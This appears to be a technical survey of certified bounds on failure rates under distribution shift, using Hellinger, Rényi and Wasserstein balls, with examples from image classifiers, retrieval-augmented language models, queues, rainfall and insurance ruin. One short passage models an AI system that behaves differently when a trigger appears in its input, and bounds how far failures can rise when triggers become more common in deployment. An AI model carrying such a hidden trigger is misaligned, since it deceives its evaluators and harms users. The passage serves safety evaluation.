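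The gap nearly disappeared on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red in the training images, and the colors are swapped in the test images. A classifier trained to tell the two groups of digits apart learns to rely on color. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets, with a share γ from the training distribution P. The training and test distributions have no images in common, so the overlap between P and the mixture is √γ, and H = √(1 − √γ).

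If the classifier is always right on the original colors and always wrong on the swapped ones, its error on the mixture is 1 − γ. The certificate for p = 0 is 1 − (1 − H²)², which also equals 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, for instance, H is 0.227 and both the error and the certificate are 10%. Weber and colleagues describe these certificates as "quite tight". They are tight here because the shift consists entirely of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which is the worst case for a classifier with no errors under P.

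### When only the labels or only the inputs shift

An evaluator who expects only class frequencies to change gets a certificate that Weber and colleagues call "a more conservative view than desired". How conservative it is depends on how much the error rate varies between classes.

For example, a classifier with ten equally common classes might err on 15% of the images in two classes and 2.5% in the other eight, or 5% overall. At radius 0.2, the certificate for all shifts is 23.8%. If only the frequencies of these ten classes can change, the worst distribution raises the share of the two hard classes from 20% to 46%, and the error rate reaches 8.3%. Theorem 2.2 gives exactly this figure if each image's loss is set to the error rate of its class and M to 15%. No label shift among these classes can push the error above 15% at any radius. If Q may also include new classes that the model always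 gets wrong, the worst case at radius 0.2 is 12.7%. The rest of the gap to 23.8% comes from distributions that make misclassified images more common within each class, which a label shift cannot do.

Weber and colleagues extend the argument to covariate shifts, but there the gap may be zero. If an image determines its correct label and the classifier is deterministic, the classifier is either always right or always wrong on that image. The worst distribution in the ball then only changes how often images occur, so it is a covariate shift. There is a gap when the same input can have different labels, or when a system can answer the same prompt differently each time. Failure on a given input is then partly due to chance, and re-weighting the inputs can't make it more likely.

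*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) divides people into subpopulations by sensitive attribute and label. Its certificates treat "sensitive" shifts, which change only the sizes of these groups, separately from "general" shifts, which also change the distribution within them.

### Measuring the Hellinger distance

Weber and colleagues knew the distance between P and Q in all the constructed shifts because they had built the shifts. An operator who has only samples from P and Q must estimate it. For covariate shifts, unlabeled inputs would be enough in principle, since the distance depends only on the inputs. But Weber and colleagues write that estimating the distance from realistic data "remains largely an open problem".

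Work on this problem continues. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) fits a function f to samples from both distributions by minimizing

½ E_P[e^(−f/2)] + ½ E_Q[e^(f/2)]

The smallest value is 1 − H², which the expression reaches when f is the logarithm of the density ratio of P to Q. The paper bounds how far a fitted f can exceed this minimum and gives a rate at which the excess shrinks as the samples grow. Apart from sampling noise, an imperfect f always gives too high a value for 1 − H², which makes the two distributions look closer than they are. A certificate radius set to the raw estimate would therefore tend to be too small, and the operator would have to add the bound on the excess to be safe.

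### Total variation

A black-box certificate under total variation doesn't need this geometry. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that total variation is the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing an input from P with an input from Q, that the two inputs differ. If at most a share e of the pairs differ, and the loss can change by at most M, then a mean loss of μ under P can be at most μ + Me under Q. This bound doesn't depend on the variance, so the evaluator has to allow for sampling error only in the mean. With 100 failures in 10,000 prompts and e = 0.04, using the binomial limit for the mean bounds the failure rate under Q at 5.3% with 99% confidence. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proves the same inequality for models that take images and text, but it defines total variation on a scale from 0 to 2, so its radii have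 to be halved for comparison.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* considers systems that behave differently when an input contains a trigger. If the trigger's frequency rises from ε in evaluation to δ in deployment and nothing else changes, the total variation distance between the two input distributions is δ − ε. The mean loss rises by δ − ε times the difference in mean loss between inputs with and without the trigger. The certificate is exact only if inputs with the trigger always fail and inputs without it never do.

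A Hellinger certificate can also be converted into one for total variation, because H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 H, as *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* points out. However, the conversion loosens the bound. With p = 1%, the direct bound for a total variation of 0.04 is 5%, while the smallest Hellinger ball that is sure to contain the same shifts has radius 0.2 and a bound of 14%. Using a total variation bound for a Hellinger ball is also looser. A Hellinger ball of radius 0.1 has a direct bound of 5.7%, but the total variation ball that encloses it has a bound of about 15%. Evaluators therefore get a tighter bound by using the formula for the distance they can actually limit.

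### Criticism and use on language models

In *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026) object that the theorem holds only for small shifts, those below a threshold radius. They propose a different analysis for recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. Their analysis approximates the trained network by a linear system and treats a shift as a disturbance added to the inputs.

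The threshold restricts the certificate less than it seems to. At that radius, um equals σ√(1 − u²), the lower limit on the mean of g is zero, and the bound equals M. Beyond it, M is still a correct upper bound, though an uninformative one. For a 0-1 loss, the exact worst case there is 100%, so no valid certificate for the whole ball could be lower. In practice, the bound becomes too high to be useful at much smaller radii. For a classifier with 15% error, the threshold is 0.78, but the bound passes 50% at a radius of 0.27.

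In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models that retrieve examples from a knowledge base and add them to the prompt. They used Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets, at a 90% confidence level. Their loss is 1 minus ROUGE-L, which scores how closely a reply's wording matches a reference text. The bound is a slightly looser version of Theorem 2.2, without the subtracted variance term and with further allowances for sampling error.

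Kang and colleagues report that the bound stays non-trivial up to a Hellinger distance of 0.2, but it is already high before any shift. On a dataset of email subject lines, the bounds without shift ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 across three models and different numbers of retrieved examples. A loss of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of replies failed, because a good subject line can share few words with the reference. If the mean loss is 0.77 and its standard deviation is 0.2, their formula gives a bound of about 0.90 at a distance of 0.2, before accounting for sampling error.

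The experiment tested the bound by giving the test samples random weights and using those weights to calculate the Hellinger distance. The weights don't depend on which replies were bad, so the average loss over a large sample barely changes. The experiment can reveal an invalid bound, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a real shift of the same size would do.

Some later work on certifying language models does not allow for a bounded shift. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk that a guardrail model (a separate classifier of harmful text) flags a reply as unsafe, but its main theorem covers only prompts that follow the calibration distribution. Such guarantees can fail when the dataset changes. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, thresholds tuned on one dataset missed their risk target on 14 of 16 transfers to another.

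## Rare events in queues and tail estimates

Hellinger and KL bounds help little when an operator must show that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses. Applied probabilists faced the same difficulty with overflowing buffers, floods and insurance losses. Such events are often too rare to count, so probabilists compute P(A) from a model, and the distance between P and Q has to account for errors in that model. To measure that distance, they used Rényi divergences of order above 1, which penalize large density ratios more heavily than KL does.

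### A bound from Hölder's inequality

Q(A) is the average under P of the density ratio L(x) times an indicator that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. For any order α above 1, Hölder's inequality limits the average of this product:

Q(A) ≤ ( Σ P(x) L(x)ᵅ )^(1/α) × P(A)^((α−1)/α)

By the definition of the Rényi divergence, the sum equals exp((α − 1) D_α(Q‖P)). Substituting gives

Q(A) ≤ P(A)^((α−1)/α) × exp( ((α−1)/α) D_α(Q‖P) )

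Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, obtained this as a special case of a bound on the average of e^g, where g is a cost such as the length of a queue. Rare, large values of g dominate such averages. If g is 0 on A and an ever larger negative number elsewhere, the average tends to the probability of A. Swapping P and Q gives a lower limit on Q(A). (Their Rényi divergence is the one used here divided by α, so their radii have to be multiplied by α for comparison.)

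A higher order α brings the exponent on P(A) closer to 1, so making the system safer lowers the bound more, but a higher order also increases the divergence. The table applies the bound to the dosage shift, in which one kind of prompt goes from 1% to 10% of a chatbot's traffic.

| Order | D_α of the shift | Exponent on p | p = 5% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.00001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 1/3 | 41% | 5.2% | 0.52% |
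| 2 | 0.60 | 1/2 | 30% | 1.3% | 0.043% |
| 5 | 1.73 | 4/5 | 36% | 0.25% | 0.0010% |
| ∞ | 2.30 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

At order 2, the bound is √(1.82p), where 1.82 is the exponential of the divergence. Like the chi-square bound, this bound falls with the square root of p. At order infinity, it becomes the density ratio bound, 10p. When p is 5%, the higher divergence at order infinity raises the bound more than the better exponent lowers it, and the best order is about 2.4, which gives a bound of 29%.

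The formula ignores how much the inputs outside A contribute to the divergence, which makes it simple but loose. An order-2 ball is also a chi-square ball, for which the exact worst case at p = 0.01% is 0.91%, whereas the formula gives 1.3%. Even with no shift, the order-2 formula gives √p, or 1%, which is a hundred times the true rate, so small shifts require high orders.

### The best order

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, worked out which order gives the lowest bound and when no order helps. The second question has a short answer. In logarithms, the bound is

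ln Q(A) ≤ ((α−1)/α) × ( D_α(Q‖P) − ln(1/P(A)) )

The bound is below 100% only if D_α is smaller than ln(1/P(A)). Since D_α never decreases as α grows, and approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, some order α gives a bound below 100% exactly when the KL divergence is below ln(1/P(A)). This limit is higher for rarer events, so the bound stays informative under larger shifts. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats.

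Dupuis and colleagues find the best order using a path of distributions P_α, proportional to P(x)^(1−α) Q(x)ᵅ. The path starts at P, passes through Q at α = 1 and continues beyond it, exaggerating the difference between the two. At the best order, the KL divergence of P_α from P equals ln(1/P(A)), and the bound is exp(−KL(P_α‖Q)). In the dosage example, P_α concentrates on dosage prompts as α grows. Its KL divergence from P approaches but never reaches ln 100, because dosage prompts make up 1% of the test. If p is below 1%, no finite order satisfies the condition and the bound keeps improving as the order goes to infinity, as in the last two columns of the table.

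Atar and colleagues' example has no largest density ratio, so order infinity is useless there. They consider Brownian motion, a path that wanders at random and whose position after one unit of time has a standard normal distribution. The event A is that the path rises above 4 within that time, which has probability 0.0063%. Under Q the path also drifts upwards at a rate of 0.1. The Rényi divergence is then 0.005α, and the bound depends on the order as follows:

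| Order | 2 | 3 | 44 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on Q(A) | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.0098% | 0.0114% |

The true probability under Q is 0.0094%, so the best order, 44, gives a nearly exact bound. A KL ball just large enough to contain Q has a worst case of 0.20%, about twenty times the true value. The Rényi bound also holds if the drift varies with the position of the path, as long as it stays between −0.1 and 0.1. For every such drift, the probability of A is between 0.0041% and 0.0098%, and finding these limits doesn't require solving the equation of motion for each drift.

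In the drift example, a single parameter is wrong. For small errors of this kind, Dupuis and colleagues bound the relative change in P(A) per unit change in the parameter. The classical Cramér–Rao inequality gives a bound that grows like 1/√P(A). For the mean of a standard normal distribution and an event with a probability of one in a million, that bound is 1,000, while theirs is √(2 ln(1/P(A))), or 5.3. If A is the upper tail, the true value is 4.9, so an error of 0.01 in the mean changes the probability by about 5%. The bound of 5.3 applies to every event of that probability, so the analyst does not need a separate rare-event simulation for each one.

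### Limits at every order

If Q is unknown, the analyst must choose a limit on D_α at one or more orders. Birrell and colleagues recommend a limit h(α) over a range of orders instead of a single radius, because this controls many moments of the density ratio. Specifically, the average of L(x)^λ under Q equals exp(λ D_α), where α = 1 + λ. In their procedure, the analyst specifies how often L may exceed each level under P and derives h from that. The result is a stress test for one chosen kind of tail error.

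Their motivating data are the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. They fit a model in which the density of failures follows a power law near time zero, but the data barely constrain the exponent. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a probability of t³ for failure within a fraction t of the longest possible life, while the true probability is t². Failure within the first 1% of that life then has probability 10⁻⁶ under the model, but its true probability is 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. The ratio of the true density to the model's is 2/(3t), which grows without limit as t approaches zero, so no finite cap on the ratio allows for this error. The Rényi divergence is still finite for orders below 3, and it can be used to bound the true probability of failure within the first 1%. Order 2 gives a bound of 0.12%, and the best order, about 2.8, gives 0.024%, about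 2.4 times the true value.

An analyst who had allowed for errors only at order 4 or higher would have excluded the true distribution. The choice of orders is therefore an assumption about how wrong the tail can be, and the analyst cannot test it with 124 failure times.

### What a KL ball does to a tail

Extreme value theory, the standard method for extrapolating beyond the data, rests on a similar assumption. An engineer with 200 years of wind records may need the speed that is exceeded once in 1,000 years. If the maximum of many independent measurements settles down to any limit after rescaling, it approximately follows a generalized extreme value distribution. The shape parameter γ of this distribution describes its tail. If γ is zero, the tail falls exponentially; if γ is positive, it falls like x^(−1/γ); and if γ is negative, the distribution has a largest possible value. The engineer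 fits the distribution to yearly maxima, for example, and reads off the 1,000-year speed. In *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) put a ball around the fitted distribution and asked how slowly the worst-case probability of exceeding x can fall as x grows.

Under a KL bound of radius r, the worst-case probability q of a rare event falls much more slowly than its nominal probability p. For small p, q roughly satisfies q ln(q/p) = r, so q is close to r/ln(1/p). If p falls like e^(−x), the worst case falls only like r/x. If p falls like x^(−3), the worst case is about r/(3 ln x), which hardly falls at all. A smaller radius lowers these curves but doesn't change their shape.

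For an exponential tail and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case probability of exceeding 20 is 0.71%, compared with a reference probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The worst-case probability of exceeding 40 is still 0.30%, compared with a reference probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. With an order-2 Rényi ball of the same radius, the worst-case probabilities of exceeding 20 and 40 are 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Each of these suprema could come from a different distribution, but Blanchet and Murthy also construct single distributions in the KL ball with tails almost as heavy. The ball contains distributions with infinite variance if its center has an exponential tail, and distributions with an infinite mean if its center has a power-law tail. In the power-law case, an insurer's worst-case average loss is therefore infinite at every positive radius.

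For orders α above 1, Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst-case tail has shape parameter γα/(α − 1), where γ is the original tail's shape parameter. The factor α/(α − 1) comes from the exponent in the Hölder bound. If P(A) falls like x^(−1/γ), then P(A)^((α−1)/α) falls like x^(−(α−1)/(αγ)). Order 2 therefore halves a power law's exponent. An exponential tail still falls exponentially, and a distribution with a largest possible value keeps that value. The radius does not affect the shape here either, so the analyst decides how heavy the worst tail can be by choosing the order.

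They tried the method on 48 yearly maxima of daily rainfall in south-west England. The fitted distribution has a shape γ of 0.107, and its 100-year level, the amount exceeded on average once in 100 years, is 98.6 ± 17.7 mm at 95% confidence. They chose order 2 because it doubles the shape to 0.21, near the top of the confidence interval for γ, and estimated a radius of 0.05 from the data. The worst-case 100-year level is then about 132 mm. The yearly probability of exceeding that amount is 0.15% under the fitted distribution and 1% under the worst distribution in the ball. A KL ball with the same radius would give a worst-case level of about 233 mm.

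Two other examples used simulated data, so the true quantiles were known. One used 100 draws from a power law with a shape of 1/3. Fits to the maxima of blocks of 5, 10 and 15 draws gave shapes of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.72. A ball of order 1.5 and radius 0.8 around the first fit gave worst-case quantiles above both the true ones and the estimates from the other two fits. Order 1.5 triples the shape, which happens to bring 0.11 very close to the true value. The other example used a heavy-tailed distribution with no values between 5 and 55. Ordinary confidence intervals for the 99.9% quantile lay far below the true value for most block sizes, while the worst-case quantile was always above it.

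In that last example, Blanchet and Murthy chose the order using the fact that the mean is finite, which they could not have learned from the sample alone. The rainfall radius has a related weakness. A divergence estimated from 48 maxima mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, and the tail beyond the largest observation may differ from the model by much more.

### Many steps in a row

An AI agent carrying out a task, or a server working through a queue, goes through many steps, and a failure may depend on all of them. Let P and Q now be distributions over whole episodes. If the steps are independent under both, the density ratio of an episode is the product of the ratios of its steps. The average of the ratio's α-th power is then the product of the averages for the steps, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Rényi divergences, including KL, therefore add over the steps.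 For Hellinger distance H, 1 − H² = Σ √(P(x) Q(x)) is likewise the product of its values for the steps.

The growing divergence is not a problem if the failure requires many steps to go wrong together, because ln(1/P(A)) then grows as well. Atar and colleagues show this with a queue in which the number of customers arriving in each time slot is Poisson with mean 1. If the server can handle 2 customers per slot and the waiting room holds n/2, the probability of an overflow over n slots falls roughly like e^(−0.63n). If the true mean is 1.1, it falls like e^(−0.55n). The Rényi bound at its best order, about 9, falls like e^(−0.51n). For 20 slots and a waiting room of 10, these rates give about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a mean of 1, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a mean of 1.1, and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the bound. The bound covers every distribution of arrivals with the same divergence per slot at that order, whether or not it is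 Poisson.

Longer episodes increase both the divergence and the probability of failure in at least one step. Suppose each of 100 independent steps shifts by a Hellinger distance of 0.1. For the whole episode, 1 − H² is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so H² is about 0.63. Even if the system never fails under P, the bound on the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.37², or about 87%. A Q that gives new, failing inputs a probability of 1.99% at every step reaches this bound.

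If failures can occur under P, bounding each step separately and then combining the bounds gives a tighter result. With a failure rate of 0.01% per step, the ball over whole episodes gives a bound of 93%, while applying the Hellinger formula to each step gives 90%. The gap is much wider for the dosage shift, which has a KL divergence of 0.144 nats per prompt. If the chatbot fails on 0.01% of prompts, a KL ball over whole episodes gives a bound of 100% from the 39th prompt on, and so does the Rényi bound at every order. A density ratio of at most 10 per prompt limits the failure rate to 0.1% per prompt, or 3.8% over 39 independent prompts. The episode ball is so loose because it includes distributions Q that use the entire allowed divergence to make the few episodes containing a failure more likely.

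### When steps depend on each other

Dependence between steps can make the divergence of an episode much smaller than the sum over its steps. Suppose each user picks a topic at the start and keeps to it, and the share of conversations about children's doses rises from 1% to 10%. The distribution of each prompt shifts by 0.144 nats, and so does the distribution of the whole conversation, however long it is, because only the choice of topic changes.

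It can also make the divergence larger. Consider an agent that fails at every step in 1% of its episodes and never fails in the rest. After a change in its environment, each step fails with probability 1%, independently of the others. An evaluator who compares the steps one at a time finds no shift, but the share of 100-step episodes with at least one failure has risen from 1% to 63%.

The evaluator can rule out this second case by limiting the shift at each step given all earlier steps. If the conditional Rényi divergence is at most d after every possible history, the divergence over n steps is at most nd, whether or not the steps are independent. The Brownian path whose drift depends on its position is an example.

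*Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (Atar, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to queues in continuous time. Most analyses of call centres assume exponential service times, under which a call is equally likely to end in the next second however long it has lasted, but a detailed statistical study found that service times were closer to lognormal. In the paper's model, the momentary rates of arrivals and completed services can depend on the past but must stay within a fraction δ of constant reference rates. The paper proves an upper bound on the Rényi divergence per unit of time. At order 2, this bound is δ² times the sum of the reference rates.

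Their worked example has five classes of customers and one server that is busy 79% of the time. The reference rates add up to 61.3 events per unit of time. With δ = 15%, their formula limits the KL divergence to 0.73 nats per unit of time, and the Rényi bound is below 100% for any event with a reference probability below 48%. With δ = 65%, the limit rises to 17.3 nats, and the bound is below 100% only for events with a reference probability below 3 × 10⁻⁸. At high orders, knowing that the long-run average rates are correct lowers the permitted divergence, by about a third at order 5 and δ = 65%.

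Atar and colleagues bounded an exponential penalty on queue length in this system and used the bound to choose which class to serve first. The priority rule that minimizes the bound can differ from the best rule for the reference rates, because it guards against longer queues than the reference model predicts.

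## An insurer's ruin probability and the distance to failure

The Rényi bounds on queues work only if the reference model gives some probability to everything that really happens. Insurers often break this condition by modeling their reserves as a Brownian motion, whose path never jumps, although every claim makes the real reserve jump. Blanchet and Murthy therefore bound the probability of ruin over a ball defined by a transport cost. Their bound depends on how far each input is from the failure set A, so two systems with the same p can have different bounds.

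### From a transport budget to an enlarged failure set

Let c(x, A) be the lowest cost of changing an input x into a failing one. This is the distance to failure, and it is zero if x already fails. If Q lies within radius δ of P, some coupling pairs an input X from P with an input Y from Q at an average cost of at most δ. With 1_A(Y) as the indicator of failure, any number λ ≥ 0 gives a bound:

Q(A) ≤ λδ + E[ 1_A(Y) − λ c(X, Y) ]

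because the right side exceeds Q(A) by λ times the unspent part of the budget. For a given x that passes, the adversary has two sensible choices. Leaving x alone makes the term in brackets 0, and moving x to the nearest failing input makes it 1 − λc(x, A). The term is therefore at most (1 − λc(x, A))⁺, where the plus sign means that zero replaces a negative value. The same formula gives 1 for an input that already fails. This leaves

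Q(A) ≤ λδ + E[ (1 − λ c(X, A))⁺ ]

The right side no longer contains Q, so an analyst can estimate it from P alone. λ is the penalty per unit of transport. A failure counts as 1, so moving an input to failure gives a net gain only if its distance to failure is below 1/λ.

Blanchet and Murthy prove that the smallest of these bounds over all λ equals the worst-case failure rate if A is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Park and Xu, 2023) restates a later theorem that doesn't require A to be closed. That theorem also allows infinite costs, which an analyst can use to rule out changes to some features of the input.

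To find the best λ, set the derivative of the right side to zero. The result is a budget equation:

E[ c(X, A) ; c(X, A) ≤ 1/λ ] = δ

The left side is the average cost of moving every input within 1/λ of failure, with all other inputs counted as zero. At this λ, the cost terms in the bound cancel and

worst-case failure rate = P( c(X, A) ≤ 1/λ )

The worst-case failure probability over the ball is thus the ordinary probability of an enlarged failure set, which includes every input within 1/λ of A. The adversary moves the inputs nearest to failure first and stops when it has used up the budget δ. If δ is at least the average distance to failure, the adversary can move every input into A, and the bound is 100%.

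Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, write out this greedy procedure for a finite sample. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test inputs fail, 5 are at distance 0.1 from failure, 20 are at distance 0.5, and the rest are at distance 2 or more. A radius of 0.005 allows a total cost of 5. Moving the five nearest inputs costs 0.5, and the remaining 4.5 pays for nine of the inputs at distance 0.5. The worst-case failure rate is 24 in 1,000, or 2.4%. The dual formula gives the same figure at λ = 2, since 2 × 0.005 + (10 + 5 × 0.8)/1,000 = 0.024. (The enlarged set itself contains 35 inputs, because 20 of them share the threshold distance and the budget covers only nine. The worst case equals the probability of the enlarged set only if no such group sits exactly at the threshold.)

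Chen and colleagues also calculate how far the distribution can shift before the failure rate exceeds a tolerance ε. The rate stays at or below ε throughout the ball of radius δ if moving the nearest fraction ε of the inputs into A requires a distance of at least δ, averaged over all inputs. In the example, moving the nearest 3% requires an average distance of 0.008 over all test inputs, so 0.008 is the stability radius for a tolerance of 3%.

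A second system might also fail on 10 of the 1,000 inputs, but with all the others at distance 2 or more from failure. Its bound at radius 0.005 is at most 1.25%, about half the first system's.

Feng and Schlögl (2019), in *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance*, object that this worst case is too concentrated. The adversary sends each input it moves to a single destination, whereas a real market contains many agents who act independently and push prices in different directions. They add a constraint that forces the transport plan to spread out. An evaluator who does the same gets a smaller upper bound on the failure rate, but has to assume that no single party controls the shift, which would be hard to defend for a chatbot under deliberate attack.

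### Brownian motion in place of an insurer's reserve

In the Cramér–Lundberg model of insurance, a company starts with capital u, collects premiums at a constant rate and pays claims of random size at random times. Ruin occurs if its reserve reaches zero before a time T. Even in this basic model, no simple method gives the probability of ruin, and an insurer that covers extreme weather, for instance, may have too few claims on record to know their distribution. Actuaries therefore often replace the reserve process with a Brownian motion of the same mean and variance, for which the ruin probability has a formula.

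The true reserve process has jumps, and a Brownian motion has jumps with probability zero, so the KL divergence of the true process from the Brownian motion is infinite and the true process lies outside every KL ball. Even a Brownian motion with a slightly different volatility is at infinite divergence. Feng and Schlögl raise the same objection in option pricing, where an error in the volatility is often the main concern.

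Blanchet and Murthy define the distance between two paths as the square of the largest gap between them. They measure the gap with the Skorokhod metric, which allows small changes in timing, so two paths that jump at nearly the same moment can still count as close. The smallest change that ruins a path is to lower it until its lowest point touches zero. If the reserve's lowest point is 7, the distance to failure is 7², or 49. The enlarged failure set contains all paths that come within a certain amount of ruin, and a company with that much less capital would be ruined on exactly these paths. The worst-case ruin probability at capital u is therefore the Brownian ruin probability at some lower capital.

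In Blanchet and Murthy's numerical example, one claim arrives per unit of time on average and T is 100. A claim exceeds x with probability x^(−2.2) for x above 1, and premiums are 10% higher than average claims. The table compares the results with a large-deviation approximation to the true ruin probability. This approximation becomes exact as capital grows. The second and last columns follow from ratios that Blanchet and Murthy report.

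| Capital | Brownian estimate | Reduced capital | Worst-case bound | Large-deviation approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 28.2 | 22.9% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.043% | 50.8 | 4.9% | 0.40% |
| 150 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.8 | 1.8% | 0.17% |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 69.4 | 1.0% | 0.094% |
| 250 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74.3 | 0.65% | 0.059% |

At high capital, the Brownian estimate is wrong by many orders of magnitude, because a single very large claim can ruin the company, but Brownian motion has no jumps. The worst-case bound is 11 to 15 times the approximation in every row. Blanchet and Murthy call the bound conservative but of the right order of magnitude.

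They also calculate how much capital the company needs to keep its ruin probability at 1%. Under the worst-case bound, it needs about 200. They put the Brownian requirement at 60, although the Brownian formula gives 2.3% at 60 and reaches 1% only at about 70. The worst-case requirement is roughly three times the Brownian one, close to the "hysteria factor" of three or four by which insurers raise premiums or capital when they don't trust a model. At a capital of 200, however, the approximate ruin probability is only a tenth of the tolerated 1%. In the Brownian model, a company can reach 1% by raising premiums alone, but under the worst-case bound it also needs some minimum initial capital, since a few large claims may arrive before enough premiums have come in.

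### A radius from a coupling

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average gap between two processes over all couplings, so the average gap under any one coupling is an upper bound on it. An analyst who can simulate the reference process and the real one together, keeping them close, can therefore set the radius to the average gap between them.

Blanchet and Murthy construct a claims process from a Brownian path. The algorithm follows the path until the path has dropped below its latest peak by the size of the first observed claim. It then records a claim, resets the peak and continues until the path drops by the size of the second claim. After a time change and a sign change, the recorded claims form a process that has exactly the right distribution and stays close to the Brownian path. They repeat this many times, average the squared gaps between the two processes, and take the radius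 from a confidence interval based on the central limit theorem.

The interval may not be valid in this example, because the usual central limit theorem requires a finite variance. The gap between a continuous path and a path with a jump of size J is at least J/2, so the squared gap is at least J²/4. The fourth power of the claim sizes has an infinite mean here, so the squared gap has infinite variance. The estimated radius will therefore depend heavily on the largest claim in the sample.

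The published figures also don't fit a single radius. Solving the budget equation in each row gives a δ, in squared units of capital, of about 37 at a capital of 50 and about 180 at a capital of 250. But the gap between the two processes doesn't depend on the starting capital, so δ should be the same in every row. With δ = 37 throughout, the bound at 250 would be about 0.16% instead of 0.65%. This doesn't affect the method, but the steady factor of 11 to 15 between the bound and the approximation may not be typical of it.

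The same approach works for a company with two lines of business. Ruin depends on how much of one line's reserve regulators allow the company to transfer to the other, and the failure set has two straight boundaries in the plane of the two reserves. The worst case moves both boundaries into the safe region. If the analyst trusts the model for one line of business less than the model for the other, a ground metric that assigns smaller distances to changes in that line's reserve enlarges the failure set more in that direction.

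Blanchet and Murthy also apply the duality to an average loss. They find the share of each claim an insurer should keep, passing the rest to a reinsurer, to minimize the expected maximum loss. Under the Brownian model, the best share is 66% and the loss is 17.63. Against the worst case in the ball, the best share falls to 42% and the loss rises to 28.86.

### Average budgets and fixed budgets

The squared cost in the ruin example belongs to a Wasserstein distance of order 2. For a metric d and any finite order s ≥ 1, the distance is

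W_s(P, Q) = ( min over couplings of E[ d(X, Y)ˢ ] )^(1/s)

As the order s grows, large displacements count for more. At order infinity, which *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* includes in its definition, the distance is the largest displacement under the coupling that minimizes it. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes this as a change from an average budget to a worst-displacement budget. The adversary can then move every input by up to δ, but can't use one input's unused allowance on another.

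A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose X has a standard normal distribution and the system fails when X is 3.719 or more, so that p is 0.01%. With order s, the budget equation becomes E[d(X, A)ˢ ; d(X, A) ≤ m] = δˢ, where m is the distance by which the failure set grows. For a radius of 0.01, the results are:

| Order | Enlarged failure set starts at | Worst-case failure rate |
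|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.342 | 0.96% |
| 2 | 3.167 | 0.077% |
| 4 | 3.568 | 0.018% |
| Infinity | 3.709 | 0.0104% |

The same radius of 0.01 multiplies the failure rate by 96 at order 1 and raises it by 4% at order infinity. The appropriate figure depends on the shift the evaluator expects. If a sensor drifts and adds 0.01 to every reading, the distance is 0.01 at every order and the failure rate becomes 0.0104%, exactly the order-infinity bound. If instead one reading in a thousand jumps by 10 and the rest stay the same, the distance is 0.01 at order 1, 0.32 at order 2 and 10 at order infinity. The failure rate can then reach 0.11%, and an order-infinity certificate with a radius of 0.01 would not cover this fault.

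The order also determines how much the bound improves when the system is made safer. Raising the failure threshold until p is one in a million lowers the order-1 bound only from 0.96% to 0.53%. Guaranteeing a worst-case rate of 0.1% at order 1 would require the 0.1% of inputs closest to failure to be 10 units from it on average. The threshold would then be about 13.4, and p would be below 10⁻⁴⁰. At order 2, the original system's worst-case rate is already within 0.1%.

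At order infinity, the worst-case failure rate is the share of inputs that have a failing input within δ, which researchers who study attacks on classifiers call adversarial risk. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the two are equal for continuous losses and for losses with finitely many values, such as the 0-1 loss. For any finite order, the worst case at the same radius is at least as high, as *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also concludes. An upper bound on the failure rate over an order-1 or order-2 ball is therefore also an upper bound on adversarial risk, but a measured adversarial risk does not limit the worst case over those balls.

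Some losses rule out low orders. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes orders below 2, because squared prediction errors then grow faster than the distance an input moves raised to that order, and the worst case becomes infinite. Failure rates don't have this problem, because a failure counts as 1 however far the adversary moves the input.

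### A bound from a single margin

Solving the budget equation requires the distribution of the distance to failure. A simpler bound needs only the share of inputs within one chosen distance m of A. Take any coupling of X from P and Y from Q with an average displacement of at most δ. If Y fails, then either X was already within m of failure or the coupling moved it by more than m. By Markov's inequality, it can move at most a share δ/m of the inputs that far. Therefore

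Q(A) ≤ P( d(X, A) ≤ m ) + δ/m

For order s, the last term becomes (δ/m)ˢ. The bound holds for every m, so an analyst can choose the m that gives the lowest bound. In the normal example, the best m at order 1 is about 1, and the bound is 1.33%, compared with an exact worst case of 0.96%. At order 2, the simpler bound is 0.103%, compared with 0.077%.

The formula also shows that keeping a system's ordinary inputs away from failure limits how much the failure rate can rise. If every passing input is at least m from failure, the rate can rise by at most δ/m, so halving the radius δ halves this limit.

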